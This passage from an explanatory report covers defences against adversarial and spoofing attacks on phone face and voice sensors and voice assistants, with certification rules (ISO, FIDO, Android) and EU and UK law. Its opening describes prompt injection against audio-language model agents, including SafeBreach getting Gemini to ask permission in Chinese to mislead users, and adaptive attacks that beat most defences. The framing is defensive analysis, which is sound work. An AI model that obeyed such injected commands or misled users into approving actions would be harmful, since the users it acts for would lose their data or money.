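This is weak evidence for confirmation as a defence, because the trial didn't compare the same model with and without it. The trial also counted the attack as a failure if the model stopped to ask, but some real users would have said yes. Voxtral-Mini itself determined when to ask, and the attack could stop it from asking. A rule outside the model that blocks every email until the user approves it would be a stronger defence.

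When a defence asks the user to confirm an action, attackers can deceive the user, as SafeBreach did by making Gemini ask for permission in Chinese. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that tests include such deception. It also proposes counting how often a defence asks for approval, because people who see frequent requests may stop reading them.

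Fixed rules on what an assistant may do can reduce the number of questions it asks. *AutoDojo* compared five defences that stopped nearly all attacks from a fixed set. Adaptive attacks got past four of them, but not Progent, which checks an agent's actions instead of looking for suspicious text. A rule on actions might let an assistant read the calendar but forbid it to send the contents to a new address. If the rule covers the action, it works equally well whether the malicious instruction came from text or altered sound.

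### What the defences cost on a phone

The two groups of defences burden a phone and its owner in different ways:

| Defence | Extra computation for each use | Errors and burden on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None for a network of the same size | Lower accuracy, so probably more retries or passcodes |
| Randomised smoothing | Hundreds of runs of the model | A long wait, and errors caused by the noise |
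| FraudWhistler | Eight more runs of the speaker recogniser | Rejects 6–7% of genuine speech |
| Attention detector | A small classifier that reads the model's attention | False alarms on perhaps 2% of recordings |
| Depth and infrared sensing | Operating the sensors and processing their data | Little effort, but the hardware adds to the price |
| Attempt limit | Almost none | A passcode after repeated failures |
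| Confirmation | Almost none | An answer before each sensitive action |

FraudWhistler's published overhead is 3.4 milliseconds, compared with 179 for the speaker recogniser. But the overhead figure seems to cover only making the distorted recordings and classifying the results, not running the recogniser on them. Running the recogniser eight more times in succession would take another 1.4 seconds. Processing the recordings together would be faster, but Wang and colleagues used a server with powerful graphics processors, and a phone might be slower.

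The trials measured time and memory, not battery use. Energy use depends heavily on how often a check runs. Eight extra runs might hardly matter for a speaker check that happens a few times a day, but they would matter much more for a wake-word detector that listens all the time. A manufacturer could save power by running the energy-intensive check only before approving a purchase or unlocking a door.

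Almost any device can use attempt limits and confirmation, and manufacturers can often add them through a software update. They can add a detector the same way if the device has enough computing power. Owners of phones without a depth sensor would have to buy a new phone to get that protection.

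## Certification tests and legal requirements

People who buy a phone cannot test its defences themselves, so they depend on laboratories and regulators. A laboratory makes fakes of people enrolled on a sensor, shows them to the sensor and counts how many it accepts. The international standard for these tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3. It governs how a laboratory plans, runs and reports them, and its main measure for a complete system is calculated separately for each kind of fake:

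acceptance rate = attempts accepted / attempts made

ISO 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so a claim that a product was "tested to ISO 30107-3" means little without the laboratory's own rules. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), from the testing laboratory iBeta, describes its second, harder test level for systems that match faces as well as check liveness. The test used six people and five kinds of fake, typically silicone, latex or resin masks, with up to $300 of materials for each kind. To pass, the sensor could accept no more than three of the 300 presentations, or 1%.

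The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes signing in without passwords, does publish pass marks. Version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sorts fakes by how hard they are to make:

| Level | Effort | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Less than a day, no special skill | Printed photo, photo on a screen, simple deepfake made from one photo | Replayed recording |
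| B | Less than a week, some skill | Video on a screen, paper mask | Recording of a set phrase, cheap voice clone |
| C | More than a week, expert skill | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face | Sophisticated voice clone |

The laboratory tests six kinds of fake from level A and eight from level B, but none from level C. It enrols 15 people, makes one fake of each kind for each person, 210 in all, and tries every fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per kind. To reach FIDO's lower certification level, the sensor must accept no more than 15% of attempts with any one kind, or 22 of the 150. The higher level allows 7%, or 10 of the 150. For products that check a selfie against an identity document, the limits are 7% for each kind and 4% overall.

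### How much uncertainty a pass leaves

Suppose a sensor accepts ten of 150 attempts with paper masks and so just passes at 7%. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true acceptance rate is about 3% to 12%. A sensor that really accepts 10% of such attempts would still pass the paper-mask test about one time in nine.

However, ten attempts with the same mask are not ten independent trials. If each mask either always works or never does, the result amounts to one success among 15 masks, and the interval widens to between 0.2% and 32%. The actual uncertainty probably lies between these two cases, because the testers vary how they present each mask.

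The sensor must also pass on all 14 kinds, which makes the certificate harder to get by luck. If its true rate were exactly 7% for every kind and all attempts were independent, it would pass all 14 only about once in 10,000 tests. Makers therefore need to aim well below the limit, as the FIDO Alliance expects.

The test of false accepts, in which strangers use their own faces, is also small at the basic levels. The laboratory needs only 25 people, who form 300 pairs. If the sensor confuses none of them, the upper limit on its false accept rate, at 80% confidence, is

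1.61 / 300 ≈ 0.54%

That is enough for FIDO's limit of 1% at these levels. The maker must also document a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 from its own tests, and the laboratory checks that the laboratory results are consistent with this claim. Two further levels require 245 people and an independently tested rate of 1 in 10,000. A laboratory would need about 1,800 people and no false accepts to support Apple's figure of 1 in a million for Face ID in the same way.

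### Android's three classes

Android ties what a sensor may do to how well it resists fakes. These are the main requirements in Android's current compatibility rules:

| | Class 3 (strongest) | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted overall | At most 7% | At most 20% | At most 30% |
| Level A fakes accepted | At most 7% | At most 20% | At most 30% |
| Level B fakes accepted | At most 20% | At most 30% | At most 40% |
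| Any single kind accepted | At most 40% | At most 40% | At most 40% |
| False accept rate | Below 1 in 50,000 | Below 1 in 50,000 | Below 1 in 50,000 |
| Passcode needed at least every | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Can approve actions in apps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can release an app's protected keys | Yes | No | No |

Sensors in all three classes can unlock a phone's lock screen. A phone that Which? unlocked with a printed photo may therefore still meet the rules for Class 1, although its maker has to warn the user if the sensor accepts more than 7% of fakes. According to Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, makers have had to measure how often Class 1 sensors accept fakes only since Android 13.

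The 7% limit for Class 3 is looser than FIDO's 7% limit, which applies to each kind of fake separately. Suppose a tester tries seven kinds equally often, and a sensor accepts one level B kind 40% of the time and the other six 1% of the time. The overall rate is 6.6%, so the sensor can still qualify for Class 3. An attacker who knew this would use the fake that works 40% of the time. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reported in 2023 that some specialists thought even the overall limit was too loose, and that a "strong" sensor should accept closer to 1% of fakes.

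Android's minimum sample is also small, at ten faces with ten attempts each. At a measured rate of 7%, 100 independent attempts give a margin of error of about five percentage points. Android recommends aiming for this margin and acknowledges that the true rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

The limit on attempts is also looser than Apple's. A Class 3 sensor may allow up to 20 failed matches before the phone requires the passcode. In the invented example of a computed pattern that works 3% of the time, 20 independent tries instead of five would raise the chance of unlocking the phone from 14% to 46%. Phones with weaker sensors must require another form of authentication after three failures, so repeated attempts are less useful against them.

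### The iPhone Duo's camera unlock

Apple has taken a similar approach with the iPhone Duo, whose front-camera unlock works only on the lock screen. Tsai (2026), in *iOS 27.3*, quotes a report that Apple Pay, saved passwords and locked apps still require the fingerprint sensor or the passcode. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) expected the finished software in mid-December.

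These restrictions resemble those on an Android Class 1 sensor, but they do not show how often the camera would accept a fake. The rate of 1 in 50,000 that Apple reportedly gives does not show this either. It is about the same as Android's limit for all three classes, so it cannot be used to tell a strong sensor from a weak one.

If an adversarial example fooled the Duo's camera, a thief could read anything that opens without a further check, such as messages in an unlocked app, but could not use the face match to pay for anything. This restriction works however the attacker made the fake, so Apple doesn't have to predict the attack.

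Apple's HomeView may use the same face matcher as the iPhone Duo. Snell (2026), in *Second iOS 27.3 developer betas add face unlock for iPhone Duo*, presumes that HomeView recognises its users in much the same way. If the two products share a model, an attacker could study one to prepare an attack on the other.

### Do the tests include adversarial examples?

None of the face or voice fakes that the FIDO Alliance lists is optimised against a model. Four of the eight level B kinds must suit the sensor's technology, but choosing the colour channel of a photo that works best in front of an infrared camera can be enough. Spectacles with a computed pattern take an expert to make, so they would probably belong to level C, which FIDO doesn't test. They might move to a lower level if someone published an easy-to-use program for making them, since FIDO expects its ratings to change as knowledge spreads.

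FIDO laboratories also give the maker the recipes and materials for the fakes well before the test. This is the reverse of an adaptive attack, in which the attacker studies the defence first. A maker could tune its liveness detector to the announced fakes, and a pass would then be weaker evidence that the detector stops other fakes.

The calibration step in Android's procedure is the closest these tests come to optimisation. The tester moves a fake up, down and sideways in steps of 10 degrees, notes where it unlocks the phone most reliably, and uses that position for the measured attempts. Testers also try different lighting and bend printed photos at the cheeks. This search is guided by the phone's responses, much like a decision-based attack, but it changes only how the tester presents the fake, and the picture on it remains a copy of the owner's face.

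The Android protocol explicitly excludes attacks that don't copy the owner's face, such as those using LEDs or specially designed patterns. According to the protocol, nobody has yet shown that these attacks work against face recognition that measures depth, but it is plausible that someone will, in which case the tests will include them. The adversarial 3D pieces that unlocked a phone in 2023 are a borderline case, because Android tests 3D-printed masks, but those masks are meant to copy the owner's face rather than exploit the matcher.

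A pass is therefore only indirect evidence of resistance to adversarial examples. It shows that the sensor usually rejects certain photos, videos and masks, which may make it harder to get a printed pattern past liveness detection. But a detector that recognises a flat photograph may still accept a live, moving face wearing printed spectacles. The low false accept rate isn't evidence of resistance either, as the FIDO Alliance itself points out.

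FIDO laboratories already have much of what they need for a better test. The maker supplies software that compares stored samples with an enrolled person and returns "accept" or "reject", and FIDO recommends switching off the limit on attempts. A laboratory could in principle run thousands of queries through this software, print the best pattern it found and try it on the real sensor, but FIDO doesn't require this.

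### Standards for injection attacks

Tests with masks and photos reveal little about how well a system resists fake camera feeds, which criminals already use against identity checks. A 2025 diagram on the website of NIST, the American standards institute, shows which attacks each standard covers. ISO/IEC 30107 covers what an attacker shows to the sensor. Two newer documents, the European CEN/TS 18099 and the international ISO/IEC 25456, cover false data inserted after the sensor. Neither covers later points of attack, such as changing the similarity score or the stored face.

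In July 2026, CEN/TS 18099 was the only formal specification in operation for detecting biometric data injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. It includes checks that the system still accepts legitimate users but excludes tests with physical fakes, according to the scope given in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*. A product that has to resist both injection attacks and physical fakes therefore needs two sets of tests.

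The international version will take longer. The first working draft of ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) went out for comment in April 2025, and it was still a working draft in June 2026. In February 2026, an expert quoted in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* expected it to take almost two more years. The same article reports that FIDO has added requirements for detecting injection. In version 4.1, these applied only to remote identity checks, and the laboratory reviewed the maker's documents instead of attempting an attack.

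These standards separate the method of injection, such as a virtual camera, from the material injected, such as a deepfake. The material could also be an image with a computed perturbation. But a laboratory that injects only ordinary deepfakes would learn little about such images, because a perturbation can exploit the detector as well as the matcher.

Android's requirements for unlocking a phone are more direct. In Class 2 and Class 3, an attacker must not be able to pass as the user by feeding in false data, even after taking control of the operating system. Because this rule covers how the phone is built, it applies equally to deepfakes and adversarial examples.

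### Voice assistants

FIDO and Android both describe voice tests, but these concern who is speaking. Under Android's protocol, testers play recordings of the owner and ask other people to imitate the owner's voice. Android recommends testing on the actual device, because a model tuned with several microphones in a silent room behaves very differently with one microphone in a noisy place. The cheap voice clones that fooled smart speakers in 2026 would count as level B fakes under FIDO's rules.

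Neither scheme tests whether an assistant obeys a command hidden in music, or whether altered sound can make an audio-language model send an email. No comparable certification test with a published pass mark appears to exist for these attacks. Such a test would be harder to define because an assistant can take thousands of actions, whereas only one kind of error matters for a face sensor. The company can also replace the assistant's model on its servers the day after the test.

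### European law

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including, "where appropriate", through measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. It does not set a maximum attack success rate.

Face unlock falls outside this requirement. The Act lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The preamble gives unlocking a device as an example. The status of a home camera that matches visitors against a list of familiar faces is less clear. It compares one face with several, at a distance and without the visitor's involvement, which arguably fits the Act's definition of remote identification.

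As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 15 to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Makers of high-risk systems can find the date in force in the consolidated text. A delay would not affect face unlock, which the Act excludes.

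The Cyber Resilience Act covers many more consumer devices, because it applies to most products with software that connect to a network or another device. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to protect devices against unauthorised access, provide security updates, and sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act classes smart-home assistants, security cameras and biometric readers as important products, whose makers must either follow recognised standards in full or have an outside body assess the product.

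The security requirements do not mention adversarial examples, so whether they cover them depends largely on the word "exploitable", which the Act defines as usable by an attacker under practical operational conditions. A perturbation that works only on image files would probably not meet that definition, but printed spectacles that reliably unlocked a phone on sale probably would. Regulators and courts have not yet settled which attacks qualify.

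One part of the Act has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. These reports could eventually improve the sparse record of real attacks, but makers can only report attacks they know about, and the authorities don't have to publish the reports.

Until the main requirements apply, the EU relies on its radio equipment rules. Since 1 August 2025, these have required wireless devices that connect to the internet to protect networks and, where relevant, personal data and users' money. The rules cover phones, cameras and smart speakers, but do not limit how many fakes a face or voice sensor may accept.

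Britain's rules for connected consumer products, in force since April 2024, are narrower. They ban universal default passwords and require makers to provide a contact for reporting security flaws and to state how long they will supply updates. A phone that unlocks for a printed photograph of its owner can meet all of these requirements.
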